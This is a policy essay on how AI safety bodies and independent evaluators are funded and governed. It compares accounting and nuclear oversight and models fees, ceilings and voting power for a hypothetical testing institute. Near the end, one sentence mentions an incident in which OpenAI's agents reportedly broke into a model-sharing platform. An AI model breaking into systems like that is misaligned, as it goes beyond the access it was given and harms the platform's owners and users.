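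In 2000 that watchdog began reviewing whether audit firms were breaking the rules on owning shares in their clients, at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The profession's association, which funded the watchdog, tried to stop this investigation of its own profession by refusing to pay for it.

In early 2001 the new international accounting standards board asked the energy company Enron to donate $500,000 over five years. An email from Enron's auditor, which a Senate committee later made public, shows that the company's interest depended on whether the money would bring any formal or informal access to the people setting the standards. The email is rare written evidence of what a prospective donor hoped to get, although Enron apparently never made the donation.

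Enron collapsed at the end of 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom followed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and gave both boards a compulsory "accounting support fee". The PCAOB divides most of its fee by the market value of listed companies:

company's fee = total charged to listed companies × company's market value ÷ market value of all companies charged

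For 2026, listed companies owe the PCAOB $280.3 million and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). A company with 1 percent of total market value would pay about $2.8 million. It can't attach conditions or hold the money back for long, because an auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind on the fee.

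The fee moved control of the PCAOB's funding from the companies to the SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and reduced the fee by 18.4 percent. It also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and other members' pay by 42 percent, CFO Dive reports. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the fee a "tax on public companies" and wanted the money spent more carefully, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Some PCAOB observers expected the cuts to weaken its enforcement. Companies that dislike strict inspections can no longer withhold payment, but they can still lobby the government, which sets the total they pay.

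The fee has survived challenges in court and in Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that PCAOB members had too much protection against dismissal, but left the board and its funding in place. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The SEC approved FASB's 2026 support fee in March, finding it consistent with the 2002 law.

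Under Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but a committee of the company's board must now make the choice instead of its managers. The PCAOB inspects a sample of the auditors' work. Congress considered forcing companies to change audit firms regularly but didn't require it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's main safety body, looks more like INPO than the PCAOB, though it does much less. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It writes guidance on testing and managing dangerous capabilities, pays for research and helps its members share information, but it doesn't inspect or grade them.

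A company can join the Frontier Model Forum if it can build or run frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and clearly intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year. This standard rises as models improve, so a member that fell far behind could stop meeting the first requirement.

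Members' fees finance the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The report doesn't list each company's dues, but the totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000, with $2 million from four founders and $3 million from six members. The tax return for the year to June 2024, copied by Siviq, also shows $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of the year, the amount of one such fee. The flat fee is a guess from round numbers, and unequal fees could produce the same totals.

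Under the rules in the tax return, each voting member appoints one director. All six board members listed in the 2025 report work for companies that finance the Forum. The return lists four of the board's five voting members in 2024 as "independent". Tax authorities use the word to mean roughly that a director isn't paid by the Forum and has no business dealings with it, so an employee of a company that finances the Forum can easily qualify.

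This board may be harmless for a body that mainly writes guidance, and people who build the models know things that outsiders don't. But guidance can become the standard by which others judge a company. In May 2025 the Forum published what it called an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further testing or stronger safeguards. A threshold that suited all six companies would meet no opposition on the board.

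In March 2025 the Forum's members also agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from outsiders and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. As at INPO, confidentiality may make companies more willing to admit problems. But the Forum's members face no pressure comparable to that on INPO's members, who know that NRC inspectors can read the reports and that their insurer will react to a bad grade.

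Its budget is also tiny by comparison. The PCAOB's is about 120 times as large.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders and four philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for a test that could make the founding companies' own products look dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test uses 322 questions to measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory.

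The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, managed the fund at first. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The second round of grants therefore came from the Forum, whose board consists of employees of the companies whose models the research may criticize. The list of subjects, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, shows no sign that this changed what the fund supports. Rejected proposals would be more likely to show influence, but the annual report doesn't describe them.

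The UK's AI Security Institute has kept more distance between companies and grants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. The initial £15 million came from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which contributed computing time. OpenAI added £5.6 million in early 2026, roughly a fifth of the new total of about £27 million.

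A government institute runs the project, and the companies that contribute don't choose which applicants win. Companies could still influence what researchers work on if they gave computing time that suits some kinds of experiment better than others, or if applicants avoided subjects that might upset a future employer. Both give a company less control than choosing an auditor does, because most of the research doesn't evaluate a particular company's product.

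### A planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go further than the Forum and start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report in The Information cited in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, and its planners are debating whether it should test models itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

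The AI companies took as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the American brokers who finance it. But the law requires brokers to join, the SEC must approve FINRA's rules, and people from outside the industry hold more seats on its board than people from inside. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, so they are going ahead without it.

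FINRA can safely accept its members' money because a broker that dislikes a decision can't resign and keep trading with the public. An AI company, however, could leave the new authority at any time and take its fees with it, and officials would know this when they graded its models. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. The reports don't cover how the authority would divide its costs, what a member could lose by leaving or who would appoint the board.

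### How independent evaluators earn their living

Several organizations outside AI companies test the companies' models. METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models and credits for using them. Others, such as Apollo Research in London, have worked for AI companies under contract. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test models.

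A promise not to tie payment to results addresses only a small part of the problem in Gujarat. Auditors there knew that the plants they audited would decide whether to hire them again the next year, so the plants didn't need a contract that rewarded good reports. An evaluator with two or three large customers is in much the same position.

Refusing a company's money helps, but an evaluator still depends on the company for access. Testing a model before release requires the company's permission, and often access to versions or internal records that the public never sees. The company decides who gets this access, when it begins and how long it lasts. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about being left out next time, even if it takes no payment. In terms of the experiment, refusing payment changes the source of the fee, but the company still chooses the auditor.

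### Protections that recur

Several of the same protections appear in these very different industries. The AI bodies have adopted some of them.

| Protection | Example from another industry | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled money | INPO's dues and the accounting fee | The Forum pools its fees, but evaluators often deal with one company at a time |
| No choice of assessor | Random assignment in Gujarat | Companies usually choose who tests unreleased models |
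| Commitments for several years | EPA support for HEI's 2025–2030 plan | The AI Safety Fund is spending a fixed sum |
| Outside board members | HEI's board, and FINRA's outside majority | Member companies appoint the Forum's directors |
| Right to publish | HEI publishes results that either sponsor may dislike | Depends on the agreement with each company |
| Limits on changing sides | A waiting period for auditors who join a client in a senior finance job | Depends on each organization's own rules |

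Pooling companies' payments stops a single company from rewarding a particular assessor, but companies can still act together. The accounting profession's old watchdog was paid from a pool, and it lost some of that funding as soon as an investigation threatened many firms at once. A pool is safer when the payers can't set its size, or when they have conflicting interests, as HEI's sponsors do.

Taking the choice of assessor away from companies probably matters most, given how differently the same Gujarat firms behaved under the two systems. It is also the protection companies have the best reasons to resist. An AI company would have to show its most valuable secrets to people it didn't select, and few teams have the skill to test the newest models. If only three or four teams were qualified, random assignment would still break the link between a lenient report and the next contract, but each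 company would soon know every team well.

Long funding commitments protect an assessor from losing its income the year after it offends a funder. That protection depends on the funder keeping its commitment, since a sponsor can decline to renew and a government can cut a budget it approves annually, as the SEC did with the PCAOB.

In AI, publishing research can conflict with keeping dangerous material from attackers, a problem HEI rarely faces. The AI Safety Fund also paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, whose release awaits a review of whether they would help an attacker. This precaution is sensible, but a company could give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing result, so it matters whether the company or someone else decides.

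Staff who move between an oversight body and the firms it inspects can compromise its inspections. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that included this misconduct. AI has a much smaller pool of experts than accounting. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's AI testing center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, are both on the reported list of possible scientific advisers to the planned authority. Both used to work at OpenAI. A strict ban on such moves would exclude many of the people best able to find a dangerous flaw, so an AI safety body would probably have to rely more on waiting periods and on keeping people away from decisions about their former employers.

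## Setting the rules for an institution whose members are AI developers

A hypothetical example can show which of the rules for states would still work if the members were companies. The institute in the example tests advanced AI models, publishes its findings and costs $200 million a year, which is within the range Curl estimated for a body that enforces standards. Its members are five developers that together earn $150 billion a year from AI. Developer A earns 45 percent of that revenue, B 30 percent, C 12 percent, D 8 percent and E 5 percent.

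Companies this large would care much less about the bill than about the test results. If the institute charged by revenue, A would owe $90 million a year, about half a day's revenue. If a bad result delayed A's next model by a month and cost it only 2 percent of that month's sales, A would lose about $112 million, more than the year's fee. But the institute would depend on A for nearly half its income.

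### What to charge by

The next table shows each developer's bill under four bases, in millions of dollars. The computing shares and the number of models are invented too. E earns little but publishes 20 small models that anyone can download, half of the 40 the institute tests.

| Developer | Revenue | Computing power used in training | Models tested | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
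| B | 60 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 24 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 16 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| E | 10 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

A flat fee requires no data, but E would pay nine times as much as A per dollar of revenue. It may suit the Frontier Model Forum, where it would be around $500,000, but a fee of $40 million would keep small developers out.

Charging for each test matches the bill to the institute's work. It also gives companies a reason to submit fewer models, or to describe a new model as an update of an old one. The institute would have a reason to demand more tests, because it would earn more from them. Fees also might not raise enough. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial reporting. If all 45 AI companies in Curl's estimate paid that much, the institute would collect $99 million, about half its budget.

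Revenue is harder to compare than it looks, because companies can count the same sale differently in the accounts they already keep. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

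Because of this difference, news reports in autumn 2026 put OpenAI's annualized revenue at either $70 billion or $50 billion. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, as Fortune reported in November 2026, which is $68 billion over a year. If the two companies alone had to pay for the institute, OpenAI's bill would depend on which figure the institute used:

| OpenAI's revenue ($ billion) | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) | OpenAI's share (%) | OpenAI's bill ($ million) |
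|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 51 | 101 |
| 50 | 68 | 42 | 85 |

The second row is unfair to Anthropic because it mixes the two accounting methods. The first row measures both companies by the same method, but only if the $70 billion figure is sound, and reports disagree about its origin. Mills's sources said it was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* says that investors calculated it themselves by adding 70 percent growth to an estimate of $40 billion for August.

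Annualized revenue is a poor basis for a bill. It usually projects one month's sales over a year, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* explains, so a company could owe more because of one good month. The institute would do better to write its own definition of revenue, such as everything customers paid for a developer's AI services in the last full year, no matter who collected the money. Each member's auditor could certify the figure.

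Even then, somebody would have to decide how much of Google's advertising revenue or Microsoft's software revenue comes from AI. Charging by profit would be harder. According to Mills, the second-quarter operating profit that Anthropic reportedly announced to investors left out the cost of paying staff in shares.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of capability

The computing power used to train a model seems more objective than revenue, and regulators have used it as a rough measure of what a model can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases several proposed institutions on this measure. Training needs huge data centers and scarce chips, so governments could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. Belfield says the case for this approach would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers do more with less computing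 power.

That has now happened to a considerable extent. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. McCandlish also said that recent gains owe a great deal to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore took less than five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, a far weaker model.

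The figure covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which discusses what it means for agreements that rely on monitoring data centers. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. If the institute charged by computing power, an efficient developer could pay much less than a wasteful one to have an equally dangerous model tested. The institute would also struggle to check how much computing power developers used, because they usually keep this secret from competitors.

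OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, as part of a plan to limit the pace of AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

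In Kaplan's comparison of several models, summarized in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A charge based on loss would therefore have been higher for GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once limits depended on it.

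The institute could use direct tests of capability to decide which models to examine and revenue to decide who pays. Developers that earn little would pay a modest minimum fee. Revenue has many faults as a measure, but auditors already check it, and a company has strong reasons not to reduce it just to save on fees.

### A ceiling with only five payers

Charging purely by revenue would make the institute heavily dependent on A. If A left, the other four would have to pay 82 percent more to keep the budget at $200 million. A 25 percent ceiling would cut that increase to 33 percent, but it would be expensive for the smaller members.

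The calculation takes two rounds. Capping A at 25 percent leaves 75 percent for the others to share. If they split it in proportion to revenue, B would owe 40.9 percent of the total, so B is also capped at 25 percent. That leaves 50 percent for C, D and E, which have only 25 percent of the revenue, so each pays twice what it would without the cap.

| Developer | Revenue share (%) | After limiting A (%) | Bill with a 25% ceiling (%) | Bill with a 22% ceiling (%) |
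|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 25.0 | 25 | 22.0 |
| B | 30 | 40.9 | 25 | 22.0 |
| C | 12 | 16.4 | 24 | 22.0 |
| D | 8 | 10.9 | 16 | 20.9 |
| E | 5 | 6.8 | 10 | 13.1 |

Under the 25 percent ceiling, E pays $20 million instead of $10 million, and 3.6 times as much as A per dollar of revenue. The UN's 22 percent ceiling adds much less to other members' bills because more than 100 countries share the cost. With five companies, a 22 percent ceiling produces nearly equal bills for the first four. With four companies it can't work, because four shares of 22 percent cover only 88 percent of the cost.

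The institute could keep the ceiling without charging the small developers more if a government or a foundation paid the difference. If A and B paid 25 percent each and the others paid only their revenue shares, the companies would cover 75 percent of the budget. The outside funder would supply the remaining $50 million a year and would probably want some influence in return.

### Counting votes among five companies

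If members had votes in proportion to their revenue and a decision needed more than half the votes, A would dominate the institute without holding a majority. The Banzhaf index measures this dominance by counting how often a winning group would lose without a given member's votes.

The five developers can form 31 different groups. A wins with any partner or partners except E alone, because 45 and 5 make exactly 50. That gives 14 winning groups, and the other four companies together, with 55 votes, make a fifteenth. A is critical to 13 of the 15. The exceptions are the group of all five, where the other four would win without A, and the group that excludes A. B, C and D are each critical to three groups. For B, these are A with B, A with B and E, and the group of four without A. E is critical only to the group of four.

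If votes are instead proportional to the companies' bills under the 25 percent ceiling, no two companies have a majority. Any three do, except C, D and E, which together have exactly 50 percent of the votes. A and B are each critical to seven majority groups, and C, D and E to five each.

| Developer | Votes by revenue | Critical groups | Power (%) | Votes by capped bill | Critical groups | Power (%) |
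|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 13 | 57 | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 13 | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 13 | 24 | 5 | 17 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 5 | 17 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 29 | 100 |

The ceiling makes the small developers pay twice as much but gives E four times the power. C pays $48 million for the same power that E gets for $20 million.

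With so few members, small changes in revenue can cause large changes in power. If one percentage point of revenue moved from B to A, so that A had 46 votes and B had 29, A and E together would have a majority. A's power would rise to 64 percent, B's would fall to 9 percent, and E's would more than double to 9 percent. The choice between two lawful ways of counting partner sales could easily move revenue shares by that much. The institute could make such changes rarer by averaging revenue over several years, but in an industry that grows this fast, the bills would then be based on outdated revenue.

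Equal votes would avoid the problem. The UN uses them on the idea that states are equal in law. That idea doesn't apply to companies, but equal votes are simple and hard to manipulate through accounting. The institute would have to give one vote to each corporate group, because otherwise a developer could gain votes by splitting itself into subsidiaries. It would also need a rule about ownership, because a large shareholder may be able to influence how a developer votes. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic. If B and C always voted together under the capped weights, their joint power would rise from 41 percent to 50 percent.

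### Proposals that tie votes to ownership

Equity, or ownership of shares, offers another basis for votes. Forethought has published a tentative plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project to build AI that could do almost any economically useful work more cheaply than people. It takes the old satellite organization as its model. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and its members would finance training and share the profits. The plan divides the shares like this:

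| Holder | Share of equity (%) | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| Eight other founding countries together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10 | The plan restricts votes to countries but doesn't spell out this group's |
| Later members, including companies and individuals | 23 | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model, or changing the goals its developers train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

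The first of these two tests may protect the other countries less than it seems to. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 percent and their nonvoting shares were excluded from the count. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 percent, and would pass the two-thirds test by itself. Only the requirement for six of the nine founders to agree would restrain it. If the nonvoting shares were included, the United States would need another 14.7 percent, which is nearly everything the other founders hold. A treaty would have to settle whether nonvoting shares count toward the total.

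Forethought's plan gives the United States a majority because Forethought doubts that Washington would join on other terms. Companies could buy shares, which would raise capital and make the plan more acceptable to them, but they would have no votes or board seats. The plan also requires members to get approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that. Forethought expected the limit to change as algorithms improved, and the limit would now have to be much lower.

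Governments could also buy shares in the developers themselves and vote as shareholders, but this influence would be expensive. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so 1 percent would cost about $14 billion, or 70 years of the hypothetical institute's budget. The government would also lose money if the institute found a serious flaw in the company's model. For a body that judges safety, that conflict of interest seems worse than having no say in the company.

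### Creating a duty to pay

A treaty obliges UN members to pay their dues, but a company has to pay a testing institute only if a contract or a law requires it to.

A contract can be fairly strong, because courts can enforce it. The institute could ask for a five-year commitment, payment a year in advance and a deposit that it keeps if a member leaves early. But no company has to sign, and the one with the most to fear from the tests has the best reason to refuse. A company that does sign could also decline to renew after five years.

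Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has moved from voluntary steps toward legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for a law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that government bodies or licensed independent organizations would do the testing, and that Amodei thinks only a law can make compliance widespread. The proposal would let the government block unsafe models and require risk assessments before companies train new models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A fee on public releases could not pay for the institute's tests of those internal models.

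A law that applied only to companies based in one country would give them a reason to relocate. Unlike a state, a company can avoid a bill by moving its headquarters, its research staff or the subsidiary that owns its models. The levy could instead apply to sales in the participating countries, wherever the seller is based, much as the oil compensation levy applies where oil comes ashore. If those countries bought 60 percent of A's services, A would have to give up $40.5 billion in sales to escape a bill of less than $100 million.

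This wouldn't reach a developer that gives its models away. The countries could charge the cloud companies that run those models for customers or, as Belfield suggests, let only developers that accept oversight buy large numbers of advanced chips. But the less computing power a capable model needs, the easier it is for a developer to do without those chips.

### Admitting new and open-weight developers

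A board of AI companies would decide whether to admit its own rivals, whereas UN members don't compete with new members for customers. The companies could gain a lot by delaying a rival's admission if buyers expected every serious developer to belong. Curl warns that rules for the most capable models may favor established companies by making it harder for others to enter the market. To prevent this, the institute could admit any developer whose model passes a published capability test, without a vote by members.

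A threshold based on computing power would miss too many developers. McCandlish said that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, and it expects this to cover more of its own models. The recommendation would also affect Anthropic's competitors, but it is more believable because Anthropic expects to be among the companies most affected.

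Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need different rules. The developer can't recall a model after publishing it, so the institute has to finish testing it before then. Other people may later modify the model, and the original developer would reasonably object to paying for tests of every new version. Charging whoever sells a modified version would be fairer, but it would raise no money from the many versions given away for free.

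Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work so closely. An institute that excluded Chinese developers would miss models about as capable as those it had tested half a year before. If it admitted them, American companies would worry about sharing secrets with competitors that learn from them, and the US government might forbid it. The institute could test Chinese models without giving their developers access to other members' results. It would need the same rule for its American members, which compete with one another just as fiercely.

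### Mergers and bankruptcy

Companies merge more often than countries do, and with only five members, one merger can sharply change what the others owe. Suppose A and B merged under the 25 percent ceiling. The new company would owe 25 percent, half of what A and B had paid separately. C, D and E would then have to pay 25 percent each to cover the rest. E's bill would rise from $20 million to $50 million because its two largest competitors had merged. Another merger would leave three members, who could be charged at most $150 million in total under the ceiling.

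The institute could require a merged company to keep paying both of its predecessors' bills for several years. It would also need a rule on votes, because a merged company that kept the votes A and B had under the ceiling would have exactly 50 percent and could block anything.

A government that misses a payment still exists the next year and still owes the money, but a bankrupt company may repay only a small part of its debts. The institute would probably be paid after lenders with a claim on the company's assets. Collecting payments in advance would reduce the loss, and a reserve of six months' spending, or $100 million, would cover a longer gap.

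If a member developer goes bankrupt, the sale of its models may be a bigger problem than the loss of its fee, because the buyer could be a company outside the institute. The institute's contracts should therefore require any buyer to accept the same testing and safeguards. Bankruptcy courts in some countries might not uphold that requirement, so it would be safer to put it in legislation.

### What competition law allows

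Governments can agree to limit production, as they do in many treaties. Companies that do so may be breaking competition law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict the market. Sharing the cost of a laboratory is unlikely to break that law by itself, but the risk grows if members agree on when to release their models, what to charge or which developers to exclude.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some coordination between developers would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit separately to the same limits. That may reduce the legal risk, but competition authorities can still act if separate commitments turn out to be part of an agreement. A law that allowed specific kinds of cooperation would give companies more certainty.

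Even the bills could reveal too much. If A earns $67.5 billion and learns that its uncapped share is 45 percent, it can divide the first figure by the second to get the members' total revenue, $150 billion. If the institute published every share, A could work out each competitor's revenue. For listed companies this is mostly public already, but OpenAI and many smaller developers are still private. An outside accountant could collect the figures and send each company only its own bill, but A could still calculate the other four members' combined revenue.

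### Staff, secrets and access

A formula that linked staff posts to payment, like the UN's desirable ranges, would make no sense for this institute. Nobody would trust a test of developer A's model if A's fee had entitled it to 45 percent of the testing posts. Yet the institute would have to recruit largely from the companies it tests.

Many of these recruits would own shares in their former employers. An evaluator with shares in a developer might become richer when that developer passes a test, whereas a German who joins a UN agency doesn't profit when the agency praises Germany. The institute should make its staff sell their shares in AI developers before they start. It would also have to ban them from trading on unpublished test results, especially now that Anthropic is a listed company.

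Members could lend computing power as well as staff, but the institute should be careful about crediting it toward their fees. If A were credited the $20 million list price for computing time that cost it $8 million to provide, it would save $12 million. The institute would also have to run some of its tests on A's machines.

How much access the institute gets could affect its work more than how it divides its costs. The nonprofit METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors.

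That is a plausible reason, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether its findings relied on the removed material. Readers still can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic paid METR nothing, so its influence over the publication came entirely from controlling access. In the hypothetical institute, an outside lawyer or a government official with security clearance could decide which cuts were justified.

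Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, an idea borrowed from banking supervision. Anthropic has started doing this. Such evaluators would see problems that a test of a finished model would miss. They would also spend every day with the people they were judging, so the institute should move them between companies every year or two and choose their replacements itself. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly when plants no longer chose them, which is a good reason not to let the companies choose.

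### Who should control the institute

Letting the companies control the institute has advantages. They could set it up quickly, without waiting for a law, and their engineers know where the dangerous flaws are likely to be. They might also share more with a body they trusted. But they would be setting the standards for their own products while competing for customers and investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while Anthropic was ahead. The companies' shared interest in avoiding a disaster could support strict testing, as it does among nuclear operators, but this is less likely when a strict result would make one of them lose its lead.

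A compulsory levy without votes would remove the companies' power to punish the institute by withholding money. They would have the same relationship to the institute as oil companies have to the compensation funds. However, somebody would still have to set the levy and appoint the board, and a government may want gentle tests for its own companies, just as the companies do. Companies with no say might also cooperate only as much as the law required. The right to collect a levy would not give the institute access to models, so it would need a separate legal right to examine them.

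A mixed board could keep the companies' knowledge without handing them control, but the number of seats needs care. On a board of five company members, five government members and five independent scientists, with eight votes needed for a decision, the companies would hold a third of the seats. If they always voted together and the other ten members decided separately, their share of voting power, measured by the Banzhaf index, would be 56 percent, because they would need only three of the ten to join them.

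Cutting the companies from five seats to three and giving the other two to scientists would reduce the companies' power to 24 percent, close to their 20 percent share of the votes. The companies don't always agree, so 56 percent is an upper estimate for ordinary business. They would be most likely to vote together on a proposal to test all of them more strictly, which is when their influence would do the most harm.

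For this institute, the best arrangement would probably be a levy set by law for several years at a time and a board with three company seats out of 15. No board member should vote on an individual test result. The companies would lose control over the money, but their representatives could still explain why a test was badly designed. If no government will pass such a law, the companies could agree to most of these rules by contract, including the outside majority on the board, but they could leave when the contract ended.
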